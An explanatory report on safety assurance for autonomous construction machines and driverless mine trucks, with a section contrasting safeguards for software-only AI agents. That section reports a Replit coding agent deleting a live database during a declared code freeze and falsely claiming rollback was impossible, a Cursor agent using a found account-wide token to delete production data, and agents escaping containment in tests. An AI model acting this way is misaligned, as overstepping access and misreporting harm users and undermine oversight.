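# Safety requirements for construction robots before they act on a physical site

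## What construction robots do and what safety assurance means

A construction robot is a machine that does physical work on a building or civil-engineering site, with software doing some or all of the operator's job. Most heavy construction robots are excavators, rollers and haul trucks. Lighter ones drill ceilings or finish walls indoors.

Some excavators on American sites now work with no one in the cab. Obando (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*, reported on a San Francisco company whose retrofit kit lets an excavator dig without an operator. The company says its machines are working on infrastructure projects for contractors such as Sundt Construction and Zachry Construction.

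Before a construction robot starts, people need to know where the gas main runs, whether the ground beside the trench will carry the machine's weight, whether anyone could walk into the swing of the arm, and what happens if the radio link drops halfway through a cut. An operator in the cab settles much of this by looking out of the window, and stops when something looks wrong. Without an operator in the cab, people have to settle these questions beforehand and be able to show how they did. This work, called safety assurance, means producing evidence, before and during operation, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

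The evidence has to cover the whole platform, which consists of the excavator, planning software, radio links, emergency-stop equipment and the people who run the job, because all of these affect what the bucket does.

### The machines and how much they do by themselves

In Japan, the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism's *自動施工の取組について* (2026), a progress document on automated construction, describes what each earthmoving machine does. Excavators dig and load, crawler dumps (tipping trucks on tracks) and articulated dump trucks haul, bulldozers spread the material, and rollers compact it. The machines need planning data on where the earth should go and what path each machine should follow. They also need sensor data, using satellite receivers and inertial units for position, and cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and infrared for the terrain, other vehicles and people.

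The technology's maturity depends heavily on the task. Samsami (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents in Construction*, reviewed literature published mainly between 2014 and 2026 and rated physical robots mature only for narrow jobs such as aerial survey. Vision systems that monitor a site and report what they detect were rated more mature. This gap makes sense because a monitoring camera that misses one worker in a hundred is still useful, but an excavator that relies on the same camera to decide whether to swing is not acceptable.

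People use "robot" and "autonomous" loosely for three quite different arrangements. Under remote control, an operator somewhere else still commands every movement. Under partial automation, software handles part of the motion, for instance holding the bucket at the design depth while the operator digs. An autonomous machine receives a task, senses the site, chooses its own movements and carries them out without continuous human control; such a machine is a robotic construction agent. The Japanese document grades the range from 0 to 5 (the decimals are in the original):

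| Level | What the machines do by themselves | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Remotely operated machines |
| 1 | Assist the operator | Guidance for excavators, compaction records for rollers |
| 2 | Part of one machine's work | Automatic control on bulldozers and excavators |
| 2.9 | All of one machine's work | Mining dump trucks, autonomous excavators |
| 3 | Work of several machines, with tasks set by people, on restricted sites | Dam construction |
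| 3.5 | The same, in general civil works | A national research target |
| 4 | Work of several machines, with tasks set by the system | None |
| 5 | Work of several machines, with all restrictions lifted | None |

Remote control is level 0, so an empty cab doesn't show that a machine is automated. An excavator that digs from a task description with nobody at the controls would be at about level 2.9, though this is an inference, not the ministry's grading of any American machine. The step from 2 to 2.9 is larger than it looks, because at level 2 a person still has a hand on the lever and can let go. The scale also doesn't account for people nearby, so an excavator in a fenced pit has the same level as an identical one beside a crew laying pipe, even though the risks are very different.

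Real jobs mix levels of automation. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism describes a beach-replenishment project at Komatsu where one operator in an indoor cockpit loaded sand with a remotely controlled excavator, then told a crawler dump to set off. The dump drove itself to the assigned spot and tipped its load. This arrangement moved only about 1,580 of some 16,000 cubic metres and took around one and a half times as long as conventional work. Some automation involves no choice of action. Snow-clearing machines on trial in northern Japan replay preset movements at stored satellite-positioning coordinates.

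### From work order to moving soil

When an excavator cuts a trench for a drainage pipe, each pass of the bucket follows from a work order. A person issues the order, which fixes the line, length and depth of the trench and where the spoil goes. Planning software then converts it into site coordinates and a sequence of cuts. A clerical error at this stage can make the bucket hit a gas pipe even if every later stage works perfectly. For example, the drawing may omit the gas pipe, or the design file may measure height from a different reference point than the machine does.

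The perception system then uses sensors to locate the machine and its boom, arm and bucket, and to model the ground and whatever stands on it. Dust, low sun or mud on a lens can hide a person. A satellite signal that bounces off a steel wall can shift the computed position without any obvious sign of error.

The controller then picks a path for the bucket and turns it into valve commands, many times a second. A neural network may produce a strange movement when the soil is unlike anything in its training data, and a conventional controller may contain a programming error. The commands shift valves, and high-pressure oil drives the cylinders and the swing motor. A hose can burst, or a speck of dirt can jam a valve open so that the arm keeps moving after the command has dropped to zero.

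The last part of the system is the soil, which nobody designed. An excavator's bucket can catch a boulder and make the machine lurch, or the edge of the trench can give way under the tracks. Each cut also changes the ground, so a model of it from a few seconds ago is already slightly wrong.

Engineers guard against some of these faults with a safety function, which is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. The standard example is stopping the arm when a person enters the swing area. A safety function should run separately from the control chain for digging, with its own logic and preferably its own sensors, and it should act as close to the moving parts as possible. On many hydraulic excavators, it can act on the low-pressure "pilot" oil that moves the main valves. The lever that an operator raises before climbing out of the cab already cuts off this oil. A safety controller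 with its own valve in the same circuit can also cut it off, whatever the planning software commands.

This arrangement covers mistakes in planning, perception and control when they are dangerous because a person is present and the safety sensors detect that person. It does not cover every hydraulic fault. If the main valve has jammed, cutting the pilot oil may not close it, and a burst hose requires a separate valve on the cylinder to hold the load up. A person detector also does not help with the missing gas pipe, which somebody has to survey for before digging starts.

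Stopping also takes room. If the bucket moves at speed v, the system needs time t to detect a person and shift the valves, and the brakes then slow the bucket at rate a, it travels

d = vt + v²/(2a)

before it comes to rest. Take round numbers for illustration (they are not measurements from any machine): 4 metres per second, half a second, and 4 metres per second squared. The bucket travels 2 metres before braking begins and 2 more while braking. The whole stop lasts 1.5 seconds, in which a person walking towards the bucket at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.4 metres. The detector therefore has to pick that person up at least 6.4 metres away. A superb detector with a five-metre range would fail.

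### Deaths on construction sites

According to the trade outlet Construction Dive, which cited the federal census of workplace deaths, 1,034 construction workers died on the job in the United States in 2024, a rate of 9.2 per 100,000 full-time workers. Falls, slips and trips killed 389 of them. Transportation incidents were second, with 244, or about 24 percent of the deaths. Another 161 workers died in "contact incidents", in which something hits, catches or crushes a worker.

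The 24 percent covers much more than deaths due to moving site equipment. Across all industries, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) attributes 1,146 of 1,937 transportation deaths to roadway incidents. The 213 deaths in which running powered equipment struck, caught or compressed someone are counted in the contact category instead.

A closer figure comes from 2023, when vehicles or mobile equipment killed 65 construction workers on foot and another 26 died in vehicle incidents away from roads, according to Roads & Bridges' *Transportation incidents remain leading cause of construction worker fatalities*. These 91 deaths were between 8 and 9 percent of the roughly 1,075 construction deaths that year. The estimate could be too high because passing traffic in road work zones may have killed some of the 65, or too low because it probably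 omits deaths in the contact category, such as a worker crushed by a swinging arm.

Japan's yearly summary tables classify construction deaths by type of accident but not by the machine involved. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *令和７年における労働災害発生状況（確定）* (2026) records 214 construction deaths in 2025, out of 700 in all industries. Falls from height killed 91 people. Another 23 died caught in or between objects, and 14 died when something struck them. Together, these two categories account for 17 percent of the construction deaths, though some of the accidents may not have involved a moving machine.

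Britain's Health and Safety Executive provisionally counts 25 construction deaths among 126 worker deaths in 2025/26 (*Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026*, 2026). That was a low year for construction, where the five-year average is 37 deaths, 19 of them from falls. A moving vehicle struck the victim in 17 percent of British worker deaths over the five years, but that figure covers every industry and excludes crashes on public roads, which the American figures include. So none of these figures isolates the share for moving site equipment. In all three countries, falls kill far more construction workers than machine accidents do by any plausible count, so preventing excavators from hitting people would not prevent most of the deaths.

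### Verification, supervision and fallback

The American rate also shows why a clean record proves little. A full-time year is 2,000 hours, so 9.2 deaths per 100,000 workers means one death in about 22 million hours of work. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for rare events: to show with 95 percent confidence that something happens less than once in N hours, one needs about 3N hours in which it does not happen at all. Here that is some 65 million hours. A single excavator working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30,000 years. (The comparison is crude, because a rate per worker-hour is not a rate per machine-hour. But no reasonable correction brings the number within reach of a pilot project.)

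Verification means checking that a machine behaves as its requirements demand. Engineers verify an excavator by causing failures on purpose rather than relying on an absence of accidents. They unplug the lidar in mid-swing, block the satellite signal and cut the radio link. They also push a dummy into the swing area at dusk, in rain and from behind the spoil heap, and measure where the bucket stops. They use simulation for combinations of conditions that are too numerous or too dangerous to stage. Reviewers also examine the design of the safety function, since a test can reveal only the faults it triggers. Some checks must be repeated every morning, because a lens that was clean during testing may be muddy today.

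A supervisor watches one or more machines, on site or from a control room, and can stop or redirect them. This helps with trouble that develops slowly, such as rain softening the trench edge or a delivery lorry parked where the spoil should go, but it is a poor safeguard against a fast arm. If the supervisor needs a second to notice a person on the screen and press the button, the bucket in the example above moves 4 metres before the braking starts. Video delay adds to that distance, and a supervisor watching several machines at once will probably take longer than a second to react.

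Fallback is what the machine does by itself when a fault, a lost signal or a withdrawn permission prevents normal work. It has to bring the machine to a safe state, a condition in which the machine and its load present an acceptable risk. Which condition is safe depends on the moment. An excavator can usually stop swinging, lower its bucket to the ground and cut the hydraulics, but if the signal drops while the bucket is over a truck, lowering it could crush the cab. Standing still with the bucket on firm ground is usually safe, but standing on a crumbling edge is not, nor is holding a full bucket in the air on hydraulic pressure that slowly leaks away. Designers also have to decide who may restart the machine, because an arm that resumes work as soon as the signal returns could hit a mechanic who has come to inspect it.

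### Risk assessment, operating limits and the safety case

The methods so far depend on someone having worked out which hazards need a safeguard. ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine safety, sets out how designers do this. They first define the machine's limits, which are its intended use and foreseeable misuse, the space it moves in, and its working life. Then they list the hazards in every phase, including transport, digging and repair. For each hazard, they estimate the risk from how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could get out of the way. Finally, they judge whether the risk needs reducing.

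If it does, the standard prescribes an order of measures:

1. Remove the hazard or shrink it through design. The excavator's designers can limit its swing to the side away from the crew, slow the arm, or choose a method of work in which nobody has to enter the trench while the machine digs.
2. Guard against what remains, with a fence or with sensors that stop the machine.
3. Warn people of what the first two steps have left over, through lights, alarms, signs and instructions.

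The order reflects how much has to go right for each measure to work. An arm that physically cannot reach the crew needs no sensor. A person detector works only if its sensors, logic and valves all work, which is why standards grade the reliability of such functions in performance levels, from a to e. A warning works only if someone hears it over the engine, understands it and moves in time. When an excavator works without barriers, safety depends more on the sensors in the second step.

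Much of this reasoning holds only within the machine's operating limits, which engineers often call the operational design domain: the place, task, weather, ground and people nearby for which the machine may run by itself. A modest example comes from one of the Japanese projects, the Tamashima–Kasaoka road works. An automatic roller compacted embankment within a stretch 150 metres long and 35 metres wide, at a set speed and for a set number of passes, and it started only after a check that satellite positioning had a firm fix. These limits are useful because someone can test them. "Good visibility" is a much worse limit until a designer defines it with a number and gives either the machine or the supervisor a way to measure it. The limits also need to be linked to a fallback, because fog can form after the machine has started.

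A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. For the trench, the top claim might be that this excavator may dig it with nobody in the cab. That claim depends on narrower ones: that the machine will stop in time whenever a person comes within reach of the moving arm, that loss of the radio link leads to a safe state, and that the plan includes every buried pipe. Each needs evidence that a sceptical reader can inspect, such as the stopping measurements, the record of the link tests or the utility survey. Writing the argument out makes gaps easier to find. For example, if the stopping tests all took place on dry, level ground and the trench runs down a wet slope, they don't support the claim that the machine will stop in time there.

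The safety argument also goes out of date if the contractor moves the excavator to a site with overhead power lines, or the developer installs new perception software. Some of the evidence then no longer matches the site or the machine, and someone has to work out which tests to repeat before the next start.

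## Software-only agents and why their safeguards do not carry over to machines

Many AI agents on construction projects are software-only, which means that they act on data, documents or programs and don't move anything physical. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* lists uses such as finding design codes, helping to build computer models of structures and writing reports. Most newer agents of this kind run on a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next.

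Developers have four safeguards for software-only agents. They run the agent in a sandbox, a separate environment where its mistakes can't reach live data. They keep earlier versions of the data so they can undo changes. They have a person review changes before these take effect, and they rerun steps that fail. Each safeguard depends on some property of software that a construction machine lacks or has only in part.

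### Language-model agents in the construction office

Samsami rates the evidence for LLM agents as "emerging" in design, project management, safety monitoring and progress monitoring, meaning that early studies or pilots exist. The rating for on-site work is "sparse", because an LLM can plan and instruct there but can't act. No area reaches "mature". The ratings are one author's judgement of how much evidence exists, so a contractor can't use them to estimate how often an agent will be wrong.

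Some of the individual results are good. In one study of bridge construction schemes, a language-model method matched sentences to the relevant code provisions with about 92 percent accuracy. That helps an engineer who then reads the provisions, but a scheme with 200 such sentences would still have about 16 wrong matches. Another study used transcripts of 94 on-site planning meetings to build a model that classified the constraints people discussed, with accuracy about 9 percent better than a traditional model's. For automated planning in general, Samsami reports the strongest results when developers pair an LLM with a classical planner, an algorithm that searches for a sequence of steps under exact rules. The LLM can turn a foreman's sentence into a constraint, and the planner can make sure the schedule doesn't put the same crane in two places at once.

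Calculation is a weaker area. Kampelopoulos and colleagues, in a 2025 review that Samsami cites, found almost no work that uses LLMs for structural analysis or load calculations. Samsami links this gap to the models' poor numerical precision and the serious consequences of an error. But a shortage of studies is only indirect evidence that the models are unreliable. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* advises engineers to treat an LLM like an inexperienced junior colleague, ask it for the method and the references, and do the calculation themselves.

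That guidance includes an answer generated with GPT-4 in June 2025, and newer models probably calculate better. An agent can also pass the arithmetic to ordinary software. Neither improvement helps much when the inputs are wrong, for example when the agent takes the load from a superseded drawing or applies a clause meant for a different type of beam.

Samsami names three requirements for getting agents from pilots into ordinary use:

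- Human oversight has to match the stakes. A camera system that only reports missing hard hats can run with light supervision, but a person has to check closely any output that feeds a safety-critical decision.
- System integration means connecting the agent to project data, which contractors often keep in separate building models, equipment sensors and messages.
- Trust depends on whether the agent performs consistently and whether a person can trace how it reached a result.

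The first two conflict. An agent with access to more systems has better information, but if it can also write to those systems, its errors spread further and the reviewer has more to check.

### Errors at the hand-off between agents

The problem grows when several agents work in sequence. In a second preprint, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, Samsami describes how each agent can have a competent owner while nobody is placed to see one agent's error become another's input.

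For example, a document agent might take the weight of a concrete wall panel from an old drawing and record 4 tonnes, although the current panel weighs 6. A planning agent uses this figure to select a crane that can lift 5 tonnes at the required reach, and a scheduling agent books the crane. The planning and scheduling agents have done their jobs correctly, and the lift plan looks fine to its reviewer because the recorded load is below the crane's capacity.

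The main evidence for this type of failure comes from Cemri and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy of failures in systems with several LLM agents. According to *ToMAS* (2026), the taxonomy covers 1,642 annotated records of runs in seven software frameworks and distinguishes 14 failure modes, and most failures result from poor specification and coordination rather than weaknesses of the underlying model. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example similar to the lift plan, in which a chain of agents had to estimate a probability. The later stages committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

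None of these runs involved a construction project, and Samsami's example, a platform of five agents for repairing a highway bridge, is hypothetical. The mechanism is well documented, but how often it produces a wrong lift plan is unknown.

Better agents alone would not fix this, because accidents can come from interactions between parts that each work as designed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checking every component cannot replace checking the whole system. For the lift plan, that means making one person responsible for the hand-offs and recording every number's source and revision date, so that the reviewer can check the panel's weight against the current drawing.

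The reviewer also needs time. Samsami cites four decades of research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which gets stronger when checking is laborious. The second preprint therefore recommends that companies state their review capacity as a number. Suppose the agents produce 60 plans a day and a proper check takes 20 minutes. Checking them all would take 20 hours, but two reviewers working eight-hour days can check at most 48. Unless the company hires a third reviewer, they would have to sign off at least 12 plans a day after only a glance.

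### A deleted database and its recovery

In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database, but the company recovered the data. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an application on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

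Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent still had direct access to the database, which held both test and live data, so there was no sandbox.

The agent then generated a false statement that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025). SFist (2025) reported that Replit confirmed a backup had restored the database. The two accounts differ slightly on who restored the data, but in both, a usable earlier copy existed. Neither Fortune nor SaaStr gives a count of the recovered records, so the claim of a successful recovery relies on statements by Lemkin and Replit.

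Replit then began separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. These are sensible repairs, but SaaStr still doubted they would enforce a code freeze.

Separating the test and live databases doesn't help if the agent can get credentials for both. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The agent took about nine seconds to delete the storage volume that held the live database (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). It had found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for the whole account, according to the hosting company, Railway (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

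Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, which carried out deletions immediately. PocketOS's founder described 30 hours of disruption. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes after he reached its chief executive, and the recovery appeared complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

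### What changes when the agent controls a machine

Both companies recovered because an identical copy of a database is as good as the original. Nobody can keep a backup of a trench wall. A contractor can refill a trench, but the fill has to be compacted and may still settle differently from undisturbed ground. Electricians can splice a severed cable, while surgeons often can't restore a crushed leg. Rollback is therefore the safeguard that loses most on a construction site, and a machine needs prevention in its place. Its developers should sort its actions by whether anyone can undo them. Driving back to the parking spot needs few conditions. Digging next to a gas main needs a survey of the pipe, a limit on the bucket's reach and a person's confirmation before the first cut. (Some damage is also easy to miss, such as the defects that a drilling robot leaves behind a finished ceiling.)

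Machines also leave less time to intervene. Nobody could have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, but people could still repair it a day later. With an excavator, someone has to intervene before the bucket touches a person, and in the earlier example the bucket needed 1.5 seconds just to stop. This especially weakens human review. An engineer can study a proposed database change for an hour before it runs, but if a supervisor approves a swing of the arm at 10:00, another person may have entered the area by 10:01. Fast hazards therefore need an automatic safety function. Where a person does approve movements, the approval has to lapse when the scene changes, which is one reason to tie it to a particular motion.

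A sandbox test is useful only to the extent that the sandbox resembles the real system. Developers can copy code, data and settings almost exactly, so a command that deletes the wrong table in the copy will usually delete it in the original too. The copy may still differ in traffic and access rights. A simulated excavator, however, digs in simulated soil, which will not include a boulder that happens to lie under the real trench. Tests of perception have the same problem. Samsami cites a detector of hard hats and safety vests with precision and recall near 96 percent on its test images, but also cites work showing that detection gets worse in poor light and for small or distant objects, which are ordinary conditions on a site.

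Simulation is still useful for finding bad designs early, but the machine also needs trials on a fenced test ground and then on the actual site before people come near it. These trials should measure the simulator's error. If the simulator predicts a stopping distance of 4 metres and the excavator takes 4.6 metres to stop on wet clay, the developer has to increase the safety distance or exclude wet clay from the permitted operating conditions.

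Stopping a machine is also harder than stopping a software agent. Lemkin's freeze was only a request, but taking away the agent's access would have stopped it and left the remaining data as they were. Most databases also discard a half-finished transaction automatically. An excavator's arm may keep moving after its commands cease, and even a perfect stop leaves the work half done, perhaps with a trench open and its supports still on the lorry, or a wall panel standing on one of its two props. The work plan therefore has to define, for every stage, a condition in which people can safely leave the job, and name who will bring it to that condition. A separate sensor should confirm that the arm has stopped, because faulty software may also report its own state wrongly, as the Replit agent did when it generated a wrong answer about the backups.

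Software failures can affect people who never chose to use an agent, as the car-rental companies found. But people near an excavator risk injury, and they are harder to keep out of its way. Railway can issue a token that works for only one project, so any request outside that project fails. No such check protects the space around a digging arm, so a surveyor can walk into it without permission. A software boundary around the bucket doesn't contain every effect either, because the trench edge can collapse outside it. A sandbox works by restricting access, and doing the same on a site requires a fence, or person detection with a tested stop, plus a margin for moving ground.

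Retrying is the easiest of the four safeguards to overlook. It is harmless when an operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a delivery date to 12 May is idempotent, but charging a customer is not, so payment systems attach an identifier to each request and ignore duplicates.

Suppose an excavator is told to lower a trench floor by 0.3 metres and does so, but the confirmation is lost on the radio link. If the planning software sends the command again, the trench ends up 0.3 metres too deep. A command to dig to a fixed level avoids this error, but the soil is looser and the trench edge weaker on the second pass. Retrying is more dangerous when the first attempt failed for an unknown reason. A stalled bucket may have caught on a boulder or a gas main, and pulling harder could rupture the main. The machine needs a fresh measurement before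 each new attempt, and limits on force and on the number of attempts. Once it reaches either limit, a person needs to inspect the site.

### Lasting harm from software and from plans

The contrast with software has limits. Nobody can recall a leaked file once strangers have copied it, and a deletion is final if no backup exists. Less than two weeks before PocketOS lost its database, another Railway volume was deleted through the same programming interface. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. They could be undone only after Railway added the 48-hour delay to the interface. Isolation isn't dependable either. In tests during 2026, AI agents got out of environments that developers had built to contain them.

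For construction, the more important limit is that a software-only agent can contribute to a death without controlling any machine, because people carry out its plans. One example is the design of temporary works, the scaffolds, props and trench supports that hold things up during construction. In Britain, all but the simplest need a design with calculations, and the more complex ones also need an independent check, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) guidance page *Temporary Works* (2026). For small, routine jobs, a contractor may use a standard solution, such as a ready-made trench box for a 2-metre excavation in firm, dry ground. Even then, HSE's *Temporary works (TW) FAQs* tells the person organising the work to assess the ground and check that the assumptions behind the calculation hold there.

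The word "dry" matters a great deal. In dry, sandy soil, the sideways pressure on the trench box at depth h is roughly

p = Kγh

where γ is the weight of a cubic metre of soil and K is the share of the vertical pressure that acts sideways. With illustrative values of K = 1/3, γ = 18 kilonewtons per cubic metre and h = 2 metres, the pressure at the bottom is 12 kilonewtons per square metre. If groundwater rises to the surface while a pump keeps the trench itself dry, buoyancy reduces the soil's effective weight to about 10 kilonewtons per cubic metre, but the water adds its own pressure, also about 10 per metre of depth. The total is then (1/3 × 10 × 2) + (10 × 2), or nearly 27 kilonewtons per square metre, more than twice the dry value. An agent that picks the dry-ground solution for a wet site can get every step of the arithmetic right and still produce a box that may buckle with someone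 inside.

A sandbox doesn't catch this error, because the agent has done nothing forbidden and its output is an ordinary document. Rollback can withdraw the document but can't protect a crew already in the trench. Running the agent again with the same wrong description of the ground will probably give the same wrong box. Review is the one software safeguard that still works well here, provided the reviewer is independent and someone has looked at the ground. The Institution of Structural Engineers holds that LLMs cannot currently be relied on as independent checkers. It adds that, for the stricter check categories in Britain's road and bridge design manual, a checker should avoid any tool based on the same underlying model as the designer's, since the two may miss the same problems.

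Safeguards on the machine can also catch some planning errors. In the lift plan with the 6-tonne panel, a load limiter on the crane measures the panel's real weight and, if it works, blocks the lift. But it can't detect whether the ground under the outriggers will hold, so that part of the plan still needs checking before the crane arrives.

People on site can also catch a bad plan. A crew that arrives with a trench box meant for dry ground and finds water in the excavation can refuse to go in. An excavator following the same plan with nobody in the cab will keep digging unless its sensors detect the water and its operating limits require it to stop, or a supervisor notices in time.

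## Driverless haul trucks in Western Australia and how they failed

Mining companies have run heavy machines without drivers for longer than construction companies have, and in much larger numbers. The first commercial fleets of driverless haul trucks, the giant dump trucks that carry rock and ore out of a pit, started work in Chile and Australia in 2008. By 2022, 1,070 were operating worldwide, 706 of them in Australia, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study for the American workplace-safety institute NIOSH. The study searched internationally for incident records and found detailed ones only in Australia, so Australian mines supply most of the public evidence on how such machines fail.

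The fleets have grown since. According to the trade magazine MINE, more than 90 percent of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara, Western Australia's iron-ore region, now run autonomously, and BHP's South Flank mine has a fully automated fleet of 41. The Roy Hill mine finished converting all 78 of its trucks in late 2025. Its owner, Hancock Iron Ore, and the supplier Epiroc say these trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026). That tonnage shows the technology works at scale, but it doesn't measure safety.

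### How a driverless haulage system works

The system starts with a digital map of the pit. A person called a builder draws roads, intersections and turning loops into the map, and a controller in a control room assigns trucks to them. Each truck then receives over a wireless network a "permission line", which is the stretch of road it may use next. The truck works out its own position and drives along the line.

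People still drive water carts, graders, bulldozers and pickup trucks in the same area. Their vehicles carry a unit that reports their position and shows the driver where the driverless trucks are about to go. The system projects a boundary, often called a safety bubble, around each vehicle, and a driverless truck brakes if its lane crosses one. A vehicle without the unit may enter only with an escort that has one.

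The last layer is obstacle detection on the truck itself, with sensors such as lidar. It is the only layer that doesn't depend on the map or the network, but it has serious weaknesses. Mine staff told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that it works poorly in reverse. It also can't distinguish a tumbleweed from a vehicle, so trucks sometimes brake hard unnecessarily.

### A collision at an unmarked intersection

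In August 2014, a driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine collided with a water cart, a vehicle that sprays the roads to keep dust down. According to *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* from WorkSafe WA, the state's workplace-safety regulator, the collision happened at night, after the control-room operator directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop were in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told the drivers about it.

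The water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had no reason to expect a truck to turn across what looked like a continuous road, and by the time he realised where the truck was heading, he could only try to swerve. The truck detected the cart in its lane but was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and couldn't stop in time. The driver escaped with minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

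The stopping formula from the excavator example shows why detection came too late. If the truck needs one second to react and then slows at 2 metres per second squared (illustrative values, not from the report), it needs about 42 metres to stop from 40 kilometres an hour, but only 13 from 20 kilometres an hour. The cart also closes the gap while the truck is stopping. A low speed limit at every newly released intersection would therefore have made the truck much more likely to stop in time after its sensors detected the cart.

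The truck had followed its instructions, but somebody had changed the road map in the software without changing the signs and road edges in the pit. The report lists inadequate change management for roads in the control system as a contributory cause. To prevent this, the software should not let a controller send a truck along a new road until someone has gone to the pit, confirmed that the markings match the software, and told the drivers.

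The software boundary can also be wrong when the markings on the ground are right. In May 2018, a driverless drill rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, because someone had entered its new boundary incorrectly. Workers called the control room, and the rig stopped about 15 metres from a manned drill. Inspecting the cones alone would not have revealed the error, so the check has to compare the markings with the boundary in the software.

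The water cart had a screen that displayed the truck's path, but its driver still wasn't fully aware of that path. This problem is common. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reviewed summaries of incidents reported to the regulator between January 2010 and May 2021 and found 53 involving driverless haul trucks. In 18 of them, a manned vehicle had entered a truck's permission line, and seven of those ended in a collision. One water cart driver saw the truck on the screen but misjudged the room available. Another misread a truck's position while a light tower was shining into the windscreen. A third driver was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats, where it can't be watched at the same time as the road.

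So a screen is weak as the main safeguard, because it helps drivers who already suspect a conflict, while a physical sign at the intersection also warns drivers who don't.

### Two trucks that moved while workers were boarding

The second official report concerns a stop that worked and a restart that nearly killed someone. It happened in December 2019, and DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mines department at the time, reconstructs the events:

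1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and several vehicles lost contact with the network.
2. Two driverless trucks nearby stopped. Staff assumed that these trucks had lost contact too, but they hadn't. They had stopped because of the other vehicles, whose safety bubbles were now holding them in place.
3. Two operators went out to drive the trucks away manually.
4. Other staff, believing that no driverless truck in the area could resume by itself, gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles that had lost contact.
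5. As the operators were moving to board, the last of these vehicles was deactivated. Its bubble disappeared, and the trucks went back to their last command.
6. The trucks sounded two blasts of the horn and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

Holding the trucks was the right response, since the system could no longer reliably locate the vehicles that had stopped transmitting. The danger was that the trucks were in "exception" mode, a temporary hold that ends when its cause goes away. The operators could safely approach a truck only if it was "suspended". Trucks stand still in both modes, and the operators didn't notice the indicator lights that distinguish them. According to the report, earlier network trouble may also have made the situation feel routine.

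Stopping a machine therefore has to be separate from isolating it, which means ensuring that no command can move it. Factory mechanics do this by padlocking the power switch in the off position and keeping the key until they have finished. A driverless machine needs an equivalent that a person can operate from the ground, outside the machine's path. Nobody should approach until the machine signals that it is isolated. Asking the control room by radio is a weaker safeguard because the operators there may have the same wrong idea of why the truck stopped, as they did here.

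The report recommends that mines define the safe states in which people may approach, make those states recognisable in the field, and assess the risk wherever staff can override safety controls. The last recommendation applies directly to the incident, because deactivating a vehicle removed the only thing keeping two trucks still, though it looked like routine cleanup after a network fault. A better design would have blocked the deactivation while people were out recovering trucks, or at least warned that it would release two trucks.

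The horn gave the operators a few seconds to react, and they used them well. But a warning is the last resort among safety measures, and someone halfway up a ladder has few ways to respond to one. The trucks could not provide any protection because, according to the report, they didn't detect a person about to board.

Taking manual control can also create a hazard. In October 2018, a driverless truck had stopped on a ramp, and the system was routing others past it in a single lane. A worker started the stopped truck and drove it into the path of a passing truck. The restarted truck took some time to begin broadcasting its position, so the approaching truck had no information about it. The worker had no indication of this delay and couldn't see the other truck coming from behind. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that every component worked as intended. The passing lane should have stayed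 closed until the system could locate the recovered truck again or the truck had left the ramp.

### The 2019 collisions between driverless trucks

Another restart went wrong at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019. A reversing truck stopped when it lost its wireless connection. According to press reports that Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite, its lidar detected a parked truck behind it when coverage returned, and it stayed where it was. It then reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive said the autonomous system hadn't failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick are unconvinced and conclude that there was some kind of communications error between the truck and the control room.

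The public accounts don't settle which of them is right, but the practical lesson is the same in either case. The return of a signal can't count as permission to move. In Queensland, after a driverless truck hit an excavator at the Goonyella mine, the mines inspectorate told managers to review how they start up after communications outages, as Australia's Mining Monthly reported. The chief inspector said that this incident involved no equipment defects either. (Japan's rules for automated construction works also deal with lost communications.)

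For a machine to restart safely after an outage, someone has to confirm that the area is clear, and the machine has to check its surroundings with its own sensors, because people and vehicles nearby may have moved. The controller should then issue a new command rather than release the old one, which may no longer make sense. The person who permits the restart needs to see the machine or have a reliable report from someone who can.

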